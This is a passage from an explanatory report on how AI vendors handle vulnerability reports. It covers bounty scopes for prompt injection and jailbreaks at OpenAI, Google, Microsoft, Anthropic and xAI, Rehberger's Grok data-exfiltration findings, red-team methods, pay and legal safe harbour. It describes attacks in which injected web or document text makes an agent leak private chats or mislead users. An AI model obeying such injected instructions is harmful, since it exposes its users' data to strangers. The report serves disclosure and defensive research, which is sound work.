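In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Piao and colleagues examined how vendors handle these questions. They took companies from nine AI product categories compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. After removing duplicates, they had 264. They excluded firms that merely put a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, they searched bounty platforms, the web, the company's site and its security.txt file, a standard file for security contacts.

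The researchers found no reporting channel, not even an email address, at 96 of the 264 vendors (36%). Only 48 vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities, which is 18% of the total and 29% of the 168 with at least a contact. The researchers divided the AI passages in these 48 policies into 422 units and sorted them by theme. Two of them independently labelled a sample of 100 units and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

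They then sorted all 264 vendors into three profiles:

- Proactive vendors (46, or 17%) clarify how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively support such reports. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, add AI to their existing policies. The other eight, which then included OpenAI, offer a separate channel without rewards.
- Silent vendors (115, or 44%) have not updated their policies for AI. For 49 of them, a bounty platform provides a form with a category for AI flaws, but a researcher can't tell whether the vendor will accept her report.
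- Restrictive vendors (103, or 39%) comprise the 96 without a channel and seven that explicitly refuse AI reports.

The name "restrictive" is misleading, because few vendors in that group have stated any restriction. Piao and colleagues also suggest that most vendors hold the outcome view, on the grounds that 82% have no rules specific to AI. This is weak evidence, because the 82% includes every vendor with no policy at all.

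The 48 policies say more about the boundary. The researchers counted 140 occasions on which a policy placed some kind of AI flaw in or out of scope. The shares below use only the mentions of each kind as their denominator:

| Kind of flaw | Mentions | In scope | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of an AI system's security goals | 32 | 29 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
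| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The paper also gives 17% for hallucination, which is the single inclusion divided by the six exclusions. The counts are so small that one more vendor accepting jailbreaks would raise that share from 27% to 36%. Ten mentions among 264 vendors is less than 4%, so the 71% for prompt injection doesn't mean that most AI vendors accept it.

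Vendors usually accept flaws described by the security property they violate, such as the confidentiality of other customers' data, and more often reject flaws described by technique or content. This pattern fits the outcome view. But the categories overlap, because a vendor that accepts any data leak between customers also accepts prompt injections that cause one, even if its policy doesn't mention prompt injection.

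Eight vendors justified their exclusions by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Others cited poor reproducibility (five) or low risk (four), or said the behaviour couldn't be patched (two). A vendor that cites impact is denying that the behaviour does enough damage, while one that says it can't patch the behaviour may accept that the damage is real.

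Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, all from before 2025 and linked to 47 of the vendors. Content safety was the largest group of incidents but not a majority, although they conclude that it dominates. It accounts for 41% of incidents (26% discrimination and toxicity, 15% misinformation), or 47% by another count in the paper. Security attacks and lack of robustness account for 29%. Yet only about 5% of vendors accept reports about content safety.

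This does not prove that bounties target the wrong problems. The database depends heavily on press reports and public submissions, and a false political claim attracts more attention than a data leak that a vendor quietly fixes. Discrimination and misinformation also often occur without manipulation, so a specialist in prompt hacking may have had nothing to report.

Policies have changed quickly, with seven companies revising their treatment of AI in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024. The paper's earlier dates may be unreliable. It dates a note on prompt injection from Asana, a maker of work-management software, to both March and June 2020, two years before Willison proposed that name for attacks on language models.

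### OpenAI's safety bounty

OpenAI previously had a separate unpaid channel, but on 25 March 2026 it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing Security Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). The new programme accepts problems that pose meaningful risks of abuse or harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". Having two programmes fits the separate-rules view, but OpenAI defines most of what it accepts by outcome.

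Hijacking an agent is the clearest example of a manipulation that counts as a vulnerability. OpenAI accepts reports of "third party prompt injection", in which an attacker's text makes a victim's agent perform a harmful action or leak the victim's sensitive information, if the attack works at least half the time. It also accepts reports that one of its agents performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale. For other harmful actions by an agent, the researcher must indicate plausible and material harm.

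The remaining categories protect OpenAI itself. They cover leaks of proprietary information, including information related to its models' reasoning, and ways to evade bans or bypass its controls on automation. If a user gains access beyond their permissions, the report belongs in the security programme instead. Staff from both programmes triage the reports and can transfer them from one programme to the other.

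OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, but its wording leaves it unclear whether it excludes all of them. One sentence puts jailbreaks out of scope without qualification. Another excludes general bypasses of content policy "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as getting the model to use rude language or give easily searchable information. A reader could infer that a bypass with serious consequences might qualify.

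Flaws outside the listed categories can also qualify case by case, but only if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A jailbreak that yields dangerous biological knowledge could fail both conditions, because its victims need not be users and OpenAI may have no discrete fix. Because of the second condition, OpenAI might reward only the easier to fix of two equally dangerous jailbreaks.

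OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular kinds of harm, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It may therefore pay for a general jailbreak that its public programme doesn't cover.

### Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as of March 2025, distinguish security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix, from abuse risks, which often come with useful features. For example, a social network may let people import their contacts to find friends. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use this feature to build a large database. The remedy is to keep the feature and set a quota on lookups.

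Those rules accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets. They also accepted injections into tools whose responses drove decisions that directly affected victims. Jailbreaks and hallucinations in a user's own session were out of scope.

*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons why Google excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounty program. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. Duplicates are hard to identify, although Google rewards only the first person to report a bug. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fully preventing them may be infeasible. Only the first reason bears on whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. The other two explain why it is difficult to pay for jailbreak reports individually.

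Brown and Jaycox acknowledged that jailbreaks do harm, and said that Google would fund selected researchers to study them and keep reassessing the scope of its programme. They reported that about one in six of more than 140 reports on generative AI had led to a mitigation, similar to the rate across Google's wider programme. That suggests AI flaws are no harder to act on than others, at least once a programme has excluded the most difficult kind.

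In October 2025 Google moved AI reports into a dedicated programme and kept jailbreaks out. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says that prompt injections and alignment issues are also out of scope, but heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* lists injections that the victim can't see and that alter the victim's account among the qualifying bugs. The two accounts are compatible if the exclusion covers direct injections that only affect content. SecurityWeek also reports that Google accepts attacks that modify a victim's data or leak sensitive information without approval, and sends content problems to the feedback tools in its products. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* adds that the company's bounty programme for Chrome now has reward categories for AI features.

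Microsoft added AI to its rules for classifying vulnerabilities in August 2023, announcing the change in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). By June 2026 it defined prompt injection as the ability to inject instructions that cause unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". This is a strict form of the outcome view, since it excludes any injection without such an impact.

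Microsoft handles harmful content under a separate procedure, which decides only whether a problem is in scope for investigation and gives it no severity rating. Staff consider how detailed the answer is, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. The listed concerns include information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm that is not readily public. Microsoft may therefore investigate a jailbreak that Google would send to a feedback tool. An investigation does not guarantee payment. Under its AI bounty terms of December 2024, Microsoft typically paid nothing for injections that affected only the attacker.

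Anthropic has been more willing than the others to treat jailbreaks as reportable. Piao and colleagues quote its 2025 policy, under which it "actively seek[s]" reports on safety concerns about its model, Claude, and they describe an expansion of its bounty aimed at improving safeguards. They also quote a programme focused on "identifying and mitigating universal jailbreaks". They print that quotation among Google's statements, but it more likely comes from Anthropic, because Google excludes jailbreaks. Restricting a programme to universal jailbreaks avoids some of Google's difficulties, because there should be fewer jailbreaks to compare and their impact is clearer than that of a single bad answer.

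### Hard cases

The rules agree on some findings and diverge on others:

| Vendor and date of rules | User reveals the system prompt | User jailbreaks only his own session | Web page makes an agent send private data away |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Not listed by name | Out of the public programme | In |
| Google, March and October 2025 | In if the prompt contains sensitive information (March) | Out | In |
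| Microsoft, June 2026 | Not a vulnerability | A content issue, judged in context | In |

Microsoft declares that extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability, although it looks like a breach of confidentiality because the developer meant to keep the text hidden. In effect, developers should write system prompts as though anyone might read them. The security researcher Johann Rehberger goes further in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* and argues that vendors should publish them.

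Google's approach depends on what the prompt contains. If a developer has put a password in it, a leak gives an attacker something useful. But removing the password is the better fix, because the model might reveal it again if asked in different words. Both policies are compatible with the outcome view, under which whether a leak counts as a vulnerability depends on what information the vendor has promised to protect. A start-up whose main asset is its prompt might reasonably make a stricter promise than Microsoft does.

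Whether a jailbreak in the user's own session counts as a vulnerability depends largely on whose interests the vendor considers. If the email assistant's owner makes it write the threatening letter, he compromises nobody's account, but the colleague still suffers. Vendors partly account for such victims by asking whether the model supplied anything new. Google excludes harmful answers that are already online, OpenAI excludes information that is easy to find with a search engine, and Microsoft considers how available the information already is. Under this test, a recipe for a rare weapon counts but the letter does not, because the owner could have written it himself. The test measures added danger, which has little to do with confidentiality, integrity or availability.

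A web page that makes an agent send private data to a stranger is easier to classify, because the attacker and the victim are different people, the victim has not consented, and confidential data has left the system. All three vendors accept such reports, although OpenAI puts them in its safety programme and Microsoft calls them security vulnerabilities.

A manipulation is harder to classify if the injected text changes only the model's answer. Rehberger showed that a document could make Grok, xAI's chatbot, give one named user false facts about Einstein while another user received a correct summary. The attack compromised the answer's integrity but stole nothing and changed no account. Microsoft lists influence over a model's output as a possible impact of prompt injection. Google's 2025 rules required a change to the victim's account or assets, or a decision that directly affected the victim.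 Under such rules, an email that makes an assistant leave a complaint out of a summary might qualify only if someone acts on the summary.

### xAI and the "Informational" reports

Even when people agree that a data leak is a vulnerability, a vendor may not treat a particular report as one. In late 2024 Rehberger reported several problems with Grok to xAI. Text in other users' posts, images and PDF files could control its answers. Grok could also read and write characters invisible to people. Most seriously, in the iPhone app of the social network X, an injection could make Grok send a user's earlier messages to an outside server.

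According to Rehberger, xAI first said it could not reproduce the leak, although other people had. His original demonstration stopped working some weeks later, but he found a way around the change, and three volunteers confirmed it on their own accounts. After he had answered xAI's questions for several weeks, the company closed all his reports as "Informational", saying the leak had no practical impact. Rehberger replied that a leak of messages and internet addresses is plainly a vulnerability, and that only its severity was debatable.

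If outcomes decide what counts as a vulnerability, he is right about the leak, because private data reached a stranger. The label is easier to defend for his simplest demonstration, in which a post only made Grok print a chosen phrase and some emoji. xAI closed everything under one label, so it treated the leak of private data the same way as the printed phrase.

A day or two after Rehberger published his findings, xAI changed the app so that an injection could no longer put the chat history and username into the first request to an outside server. But Grok still loaded images from outside servers, which Rehberger considered the root cause. In January 2025 xAI released a separate Grok app for the iPhone, and he found the same leak in it.

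By February 2026 xAI had published its reporting rules. It asks researchers to send "model safety issues", including prompt injection and jailbreaking, to a safety mailbox, and product security issues to its bounty programme on HackerOne, where the lowest rating, "Informational", earns nothing. Rehberger's most serious finding is hard to classify under these rules because it used prompt injection to cause a product security failure.

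On 3 June 2026 the security company Adversa AI reported to xAI, both directly and through its HackerOne programme, that hidden instructions in web content could make Grok leak users' personal data and chats. Cyber Security News reports that xAI acknowledged the ticket but gave no timetable for a mitigation and did not answer follow-ups on 4 and 10 August. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) lists the flaw as unpatched, but the entry is an AI-generated summary and adds no independent test. According to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026), Grok was still leaking the data on 20 August, eleven weeks after Adversa's report.

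## How specialists work within security programmes

Johann Rehberger and Adversa AI found leaks in Grok as outsiders. Other specialists do similar work as employees, contractors, bounty hunters, academics, government testers or contestants. Their role determines which systems they may test, who pays them, and whether they can talk about what they find.

### Who does the work

When people first began attacking chatbots in large numbers, hardly anyone did it as a job. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023) in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT was released. They began with the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaks and asked each to suggest others. The participants included professors, software engineers, an artist, a game designer, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems with the owner's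 permission) and a person who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

The red teamers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed acted mainly out of curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harm that models might do. The researchers concluded that red teaming a language model is a manual, non-malicious activity in which people look for a model's limits and rely heavily on one another's discoveries. Their recruitment may partly explain why they found it non-malicious, since people with malicious aims are unlikely to post their methods publicly and then agree to an interview.

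By 2026 the work had become an academic specialism. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Fifteen were PhD students and one was a high school student. The researchers had also invited 16 people from industry, but only three accepted. Companies usually keep their red teaming confidential, so both interview studies describe publicly visible work better than commercial work.

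The participants' training shaped how they saw the task. Twenty of the 22 treated it as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and judged their work by attack success rate and how much of the space they had covered. The other two, who came from language processing, treated it as classification, in which a tester checks answers against labels agreed in advance. Nineteen worked only with single prompts, and their datasets would therefore miss a manipulation that builds up over a conversation. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues left out projects on security exploits, so their findings apply more to harmful content than to hijacked agents.

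*Organization Matters* (2025), another interview study, includes red teamers inside companies as well as academics. A 22-year-old outsourced tester gave his field as "Depends". Another participant, a 19-year-old on an eight-person team at a technology company, worked on subjects that included race.

Governments also employ testers. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have given government researchers access to their models, and that those researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, built Inspect, one of the two tools contestants could use to submit findings at DEF CON in 2024.

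### Routes into the job

Joey Melo was a penetration tester who taught himself about AI in his spare time. In March 2025, the security company Pangea ran a contest in which entrants had to talk a chatbot into revealing passwords, with stronger safeguards at each level. Melo spent the whole month on the contest and beat every level, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*. Pangea hired him that June, and CrowdStrike bought Pangea later in the year. He is now a principal security researcher at CrowdStrike and has also completed all 39 challenges of HackAPrompt 2.0.

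Melo told IT Brew in *What an AI red teamer thinks about the breakability of today's LLMs* that attacking in ordinary language had made the field accessible to people without much technical experience. He thought experienced hackers still had an advantage because they know what damage an attacker could do with a weakness. That knowledge matters in triage, where vendors often reject reports that don't demonstrate impact.

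Marco Figueroa worked as a threat hunter at Intel and now leads Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme, according to *AI Is Already Replacing Cybersecurity Jobs*, an episode of the podcast *The Hacker's Cache*.

In an account that CSET published, the winner of the best-submission prize at DEF CON attributes their success to a sense of where a false answer would hurt someone and a general understanding of what language models do badly. The winner also concluded that testers need subject experts. A company that wants its model to give legal advice, for instance, should have lawyers design the tests and judge the answers.

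Such careers are not typical of contest entrants. More than 1,000 people took part in Pangea's contest, and Melo is the only one either article describes as getting a job from it.

### An authorised engagement

A researcher hired by the company that makes the email assistant needs written permission before she starts testing it. The permission must name the product, the accounts she may use, the dates and anything she must not do. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for organisations that use the bounty platform, recommends listing every component under test, including the services the model can reach, and stating forbidden outcomes concretely, for example that the assistant should not access other users' data.

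Ideally the company gives the specialist a separate copy of the product filled with invented data, and postpones non-urgent updates until she has finished. If the company updates the model between two tests, she won't know whether its change or her own caused a different result. A bounty hunter often has to test the live product instead. Anthropic requires bounty hunters to register with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne name to their requests, which helps its staff distinguish research from a real attack.

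The researcher then maps the product by listing what the assistant reads (messages, attachments, calendar entries, old documents) and what it can do (draft, send, delete). The company can save her time by supplying a diagram of how data moves through the system. Melo, who often works without one, first establishes what a chatbot is for, what it can do and how strong its safeguards are. The most important places on the map are those where a stranger's text can influence an action the owner would regret.

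Next she chooses the harms to test. For the assistant these might be sending private mail to an outsider, deleting messages, and giving a summary that misleads the owner. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, written for the model-evaluation company Scale AI, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) advise testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they begin. They recommend scoring the request separately from the answer. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Without that rule, an assistant that never forwarded anything, even for its owner, would get a perfect score.

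She can now probe the assistant by category, using a published taxonomy as a checklist and noting the categories in which she finds nothing. She tests the whole assistant with its tools connected, because a model that seems safe in a chat window may behave differently when it can send mail. Oathout and colleagues similarly advise testing for cyber misuse by running the model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs.

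If the assistant forwards a test message to an outside address, the specialist has to isolate the cause. She replaces the injected email with an ordinary one to check whether the assistant forwards messages anyway. She can then switch off the memory, the document search and other components one at a time in the test copy. She may find that the assistant can send mail to new addresses without its owner's approval, which the developer can correct even if the model remains open to manipulation. Isolating the cause also affects her pay on a bounty programme, because Anthropic, for example, gives a single reward for several vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause.

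She should stop once she has shown that the flaw exists. Anthropic tells researchers not to exploit a flaw further than is "minimally required" to prove it, not to keep any data they collect, and to report any data they see by accident. For the forwarding flaw, one invented message sent from one of her own accounts to another is enough. Opening a stranger's mailbox would prove nothing more and could harm someone.

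The minimum proof is harder to define for a jailbreak. Making a model produce a harmless phrase shows little about its safeguards, as the HackAPrompt contest illustrated, while a full set of dangerous answers is what the safeguards exist to prevent. Some programmes define in advance what researchers must demonstrate. HackerOne suggests "flags", which are fixed targets with fixed rewards, such as $250 for making a model generate an image that contains blood. Anthropic gives the researchers in its private jailbreak programme a set of test questions.

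A specialist records every trial during an engagement, including the failures. OpenAI requires an injection to work at least half the time, so a report of five successes is misleading if it omits twenty failed attempts. A reviewer must also be able to check the record. At DEF CON, the eventual winner first submitted eight prompts with detailed success statistics, and a reviewer replied that the top tier required 20. The organisers started requiring entries in English because the judges had struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean.

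After the company has changed the assistant, the specialist repeats the original tests, tries variants, and checks that the assistant still does its ordinary work. A few failed attempts are weak evidence of a fix. If an injection worked one time in ten before the change, and the attempts are independent, it would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time even if the company had fixed nothing. She would need 29 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%.

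### What a good report contains

Automated platforms now write part of the report. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes one that records each attack as a "finding", with a severity level, a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the model complied, the prompt and the response, the method used, and a link to the whole conversation. The platform also adds the matching categories from OWASP, MITRE ATLAS, NIST and Google's security framework.

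Those fields describe what the model did. Triage staff also need to know what the product was supposed to do and who would suffer. For the forwarding flaw, a complete report would contain:

- a sentence stating the outcome, for example that an email from a stranger can make the assistant send private messages to him;
- the product, model version, settings, account type and dates of the tests;
- the steps and the exact input, with the full conversation, sent only through the vendor's reporting channel;
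- the expected behaviour beside the actual behaviour;
- the number of attempts and successes, including the trials with ordinary emails;
- what the attacker needs, what the victim has to do, and what the victim loses;
- a statement of any real data the researcher saw;
- the likely root cause, a possible remedy and anything she did not test.

Even if a flaw is real, Anthropic pays no reward when the report isn't detailed enough for its staff to reproduce the problem. It asks for a working demonstration and for one vulnerability per report, unless the researcher has to combine several to show the impact. It may close false or purely theoretical reports from scanners or AI models as "Not Applicable". So a researcher can use a model to draft her report, but she has to verify the vulnerability herself.

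### Access, pay and secrecy

Advertised pay varies widely. Horizon3.ai, which sells automated penetration testing, offered a salary of $238,000 to $280,000 in *Principal Attack Engineer, AI/LLM* (2026), a job advertisement from October. Mercor's *Bilingual German Generalist Expert* offered $48 to $52 an hour for part-time work writing and classifying German prompts on sensitive topics. These are only two advertisements, and the jobs are very different. The Horizon3.ai job requires deep experience of offensive security and makes the employee responsible for the company's research direction.

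OpenAI selects contractors for its red-teaming network through an application process and commissions them when it needs them. CyberScoop reports that some take part for as little as five to ten hours a year.

Bounty hunters take on more financial risk. For an AI product with some safeguards, HackerOne recommends minimum rewards of $5,000 for a critical report, $2,000 for high severity, $750 for medium and $200 for low. For products already tested extensively, it recommends $10,000, $5,000, $2,000 and $500. The reward also depends heavily on how a finding is classified. HackerOne's sample price list offers $5,000 for a leak of hidden system prompts or sensitive request data, but $500 if the leaked prompt contains nothing sensitive.

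Earnings can be modest. Brown and Jaycox put Google's total payments in the first year of its rewards for generative AI at just over $50,000. Google received more than 140 reports, about one in six of which led to a mitigation, so it paid an average of roughly $360 per report received, or $2,100 per report that led to a mitigation. These figures are from December 2024, and interest has grown since. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why bounty programmes reject reports, cites an October 2025 HackerOne report that found a 210% rise in AI vulnerability reports.

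Contests pay more money to fewer people. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has relaunched its arena with $300,000 in prizes for new ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

Programmes also differ in how much they let specialists disclose. Google pays researchers only if they give it time to fix a flaw before publishing, but does not otherwise try to control what they disclose. Brown and Jaycox summarise the policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". Members of Anthropic's private jailbreak programme sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to discuss even a jailbreak that Anthropic has already fixed.

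In general terms, the settings compare as follows:

| Setting | Access | Pay | Secrecy | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company red team | Internal systems and unreleased models | Salary | Employer decides what to publish | Employer's permission |
| Contractor | Whatever the client provides | By the hour or project | Set by contract | Set by contract |
| Public bounty | Usually the same as any customer's | Per valid report | Usually until the vendor agrees to publication | Safe harbour, if the vendor offers one |
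| Private bounty | Sometimes unreleased safeguards or free use of a model | Per valid report, often at higher rates | Often a non-disclosure agreement | Programme terms |
| Contest | Targets chosen by the organisers | Prizes | Set by the contest rules | Set by the contest rules |
| Independent research | Public products and open models | Salary, grant or nothing | Researcher's choice, within the vendor's rules | Often uncertain |

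More access does not guarantee better coverage. *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (Goldman, 2025) describes a report in which Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village at DEF CON, called AI red teaming "B.S." He argued that a small team at any company, university or government agency will always overlook some use of a model, and that organisations should share information about flaws and fix them together, as they do with other software. This is a strong argument against relying on an internal team alone. But outsiders can't replace that team, because they can't test a safeguard before its release unless the company gives them access.

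### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic has tried most of these arrangements. Until the summer of 2024, it ran a small, invitation-only bounty on HackerOne for safety problems in its released models. It then invited researchers to attack unreleased safeguards. According to *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cybersecurity. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to make the model answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

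The safeguards were an early version of Constitutional Classifiers, safety classifiers that Anthropic trains from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic later reported that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the test, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. They averaged about 16 hours each, though some probably did far more. The result is good evidence that the safeguards could withstand skilled people working for a few days, but weaker evidence that they could withstand a determined group working for months.

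In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum reward to $25,000 for a test of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, again before their release. That test closed on 18 May. Four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4 and began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public forums.

By spring 2026 the private programme had become permanent, with a maximum reward of $35,000. Researchers apply, sign the non-disclosure agreement and receive free access to a copy of the latest model with its classifiers. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* rewards only jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological information across many questions, and pays according to how detailed and accurate the answers are. The rising maximum could mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or that Anthropic considers them more dangerous as its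 models improve.

On 7 May 2026 Anthropic opened a public bounty for flaws in its infrastructure and code. It replaced an unpaid disclosure programme, which closed to new reports the same day (Anthropic, 2026). The change did little for people who attack the model itself, because the rules still exclude jailbreaks and harmful content and direct researchers to an email address. Flaws in how an agent handles permissions can qualify, though. Anthropic still welcomes reports of ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, but warns that it will probably close many of them as duplicates while it works on a broader fix.

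When Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026 after a suspension, it opened another HackerOne channel, this one for jailbreaks that unblock dangerous cybersecurity tasks. A researcher therefore has to send a universal biological jailbreak to the private programme, a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 to the new channel, most other jailbreaks to the email address, and a flaw in Anthropic's code to the public bounty.

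The safeguards on Fable 5 also restrict the specialists who might use it as a tool. Anthropic expects to block penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work, among other activities, until it can limit access to people it knows are legitimate. Its reason is that these activities deliberately resemble attacks, so a classifier often can't distinguish a tester from a criminal by the request alone.

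### Safe harbour and its gaps

A researcher who finds a flaw without permission may face a lawsuit, a criminal charge or the loss of her account. In the United States, the main legal risks come from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is the general law against hacking, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software.

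The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the first of these laws. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Showing that an assistant leaks mail is clearly security research, but showing that it gives worse advice to speakers of a particular dialect may not be. The policy also covers only federal prosecutors, so it doesn't stop a company from suing.

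In 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to recommend a copyright-law exemption for AI research, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported, but its reasoning was useful to researchers. Geiger and Chopra explain for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy that the Office did not regard prompt injection or jailbreak prompts as bypassing a technical lock in the sense of section 1201. It took the same view of opening a new account after a ban and of getting around limits on the number of requests.

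A company that threatens to sue under section 1201 over a jailbreak therefore has a weak case. But the Office's view is not an exemption, and it doesn't affect the anti-hacking law. Someone who breaks encryption to study bias in a model could still be liable, because the existing exemption protects only research done for security. Geiger and Chopra list discrimination, toxicity and inaccuracy among the subjects that current protections may not cover.

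The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions closed on 24 August 2026, and supporters of the ten proposed classes have until 7 December to submit their first evidence. Any exemption that nobody requested by the August deadline must wait for the following round.

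Companies can fill part of the gap themselves. On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it authorises good-faith testing of a model's behaviour, including attempts to bypass its safeguards. The company also promises not to take legal action, and to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour, for conventional security research, by default in new programmes, but companies must opt in to the AI version. Adopting it does not widen the programme's scope, so a researcher may be protected when testing a jailbreak but receive no reward for finding it.

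The exact wording of a company's legal protection for researchers matters most in a dispute. HackerOne recommends that a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and should not withdraw protection afterwards. If the two sides disagree, HackerOne recommends that they look to common practice in the profession. Anthropic, in its public bounty, promises not to sue researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow its rules, but reserves that judgement for its "sole determination". A researcher who stays well within the rules has little to fear from this clause, but one whose test accidentally exposed a customer's data has more reason to worry.

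Many safe harbour promises also don't cover account bans. Anthropic's clause, for example, mentions only legal action. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discourage independent safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who reveal flaws. A ban may deter researchers more than a lawsuit, because it is easy for the company to impose and stops the research immediately. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes that a safe harbour should protect legitimate testers from suspension as well as legal claims, on conditions such as responsible disclosure and no misuse of sensitive data.

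A vendor can authorise tests only on its own systems. If an email assistant connects to another company's calendar, permission from the assistant's maker does not cover tests on the calendar. OpenAI states that tests of the protocol connecting its agents to outside tools must comply with the terms of any third party involved.

### What automated tools do better

Red teaming was a manual activity when Inie and colleagues defined it. One of the three, Leon Derczynski, released garak, a tool that automates much of it, in June 2023. Garak is now an open-source project at Nvidia, which released version 0.17.0 in September 2026. It has three main parts: "probes" send known kinds of attack, "generators" connect the tool to the model under test, and "detectors" check each answer for signs that the attack worked. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) recommends it to teams that have built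 an internal chatbot on an open model.

Such tools are clearly better than people at running large numbers of tests and repeating them. Oathout and colleagues report results for 1,849 prompts on cyber misuse. The violation rate was 44% for the leading open-weight model, under 16% for every closed frontier model, and below 1% for the best two of those. A person who tried 50 of the prompts on one of the best two would probably see no violations and might conclude that the model never produces them. Software can also rerun the full set after every update, which few people would have the patience to do by hand.

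Automated attackers can also search for new wording. Those that Nasr and colleagues used in 2025 beat published filters far more often than a fixed set of known attacks did. Reinforcement learning can train a model to be such an attacker by rewarding it for successful attempts. The guest on CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described this training and jailbreaks found on small open models that worked unchanged on frontier systems. Software is now the better choice for a search with a clear measure of success.

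Automated testing is limited mainly by how it measures success. A detector can easily check whether a test message has left the mailbox. It will have more trouble recognising a summary that misleads the mailbox's owner by leaving out a complaint, because nothing in the summary is false or forbidden. Oathout and colleagues likewise want cybersecurity experts to judge whether what a coding agent has built is dangerous. People must also decide which harms to look for. At DEF CON, software could have sent thousands of questions about invented laws, but only after a person noticed that legal advice was missing from the model card.

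Companies' spending suggests they still need people for new ideas. Gray Swan launched its $300,000 arena in October 2026, when automated attackers were already in use. Horizon3.ai has advertised for an engineer to turn original attack research into features of its automated product. A person would find a new kind of weakness once, and the software would then look for it in every customer's system.

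This evidence comes largely from companies that sell testing, and it doesn't compare people and machines on the same task. The subtitle of *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, "From Weeks to Hours", is a claim about speed, but a faster tool may simply find more variants of one flaw. Several researchers interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had noticed in their own work that prompts generated in large numbers often differed by only a few words.

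## Reproducing a report and grading its severity

When the maker of the email assistant receives a report of the forwarding flaw, its triage staff try to reproduce the flaw. Conventional software usually gives the same result when someone repeats the same steps, but a language model given identical input may forward the private message on the first attempt and write an ordinary summary on the second. If a vendor can't reproduce a flaw, as xAI first said of Rehberger's leak, the flaw may be absent, or the staff may have stopped trying too soon.

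### Why the same input gives different results

A language model calculates a probability for every token it could produce next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that after the injected email, the model gives a 10% probability to the token that begins a harmful command to send mail, and 90% to tokens that begin a summary. About one run in ten will then start with the command. Each token drawn affects the probabilities of those that follow, so a single early draw can change the whole answer.

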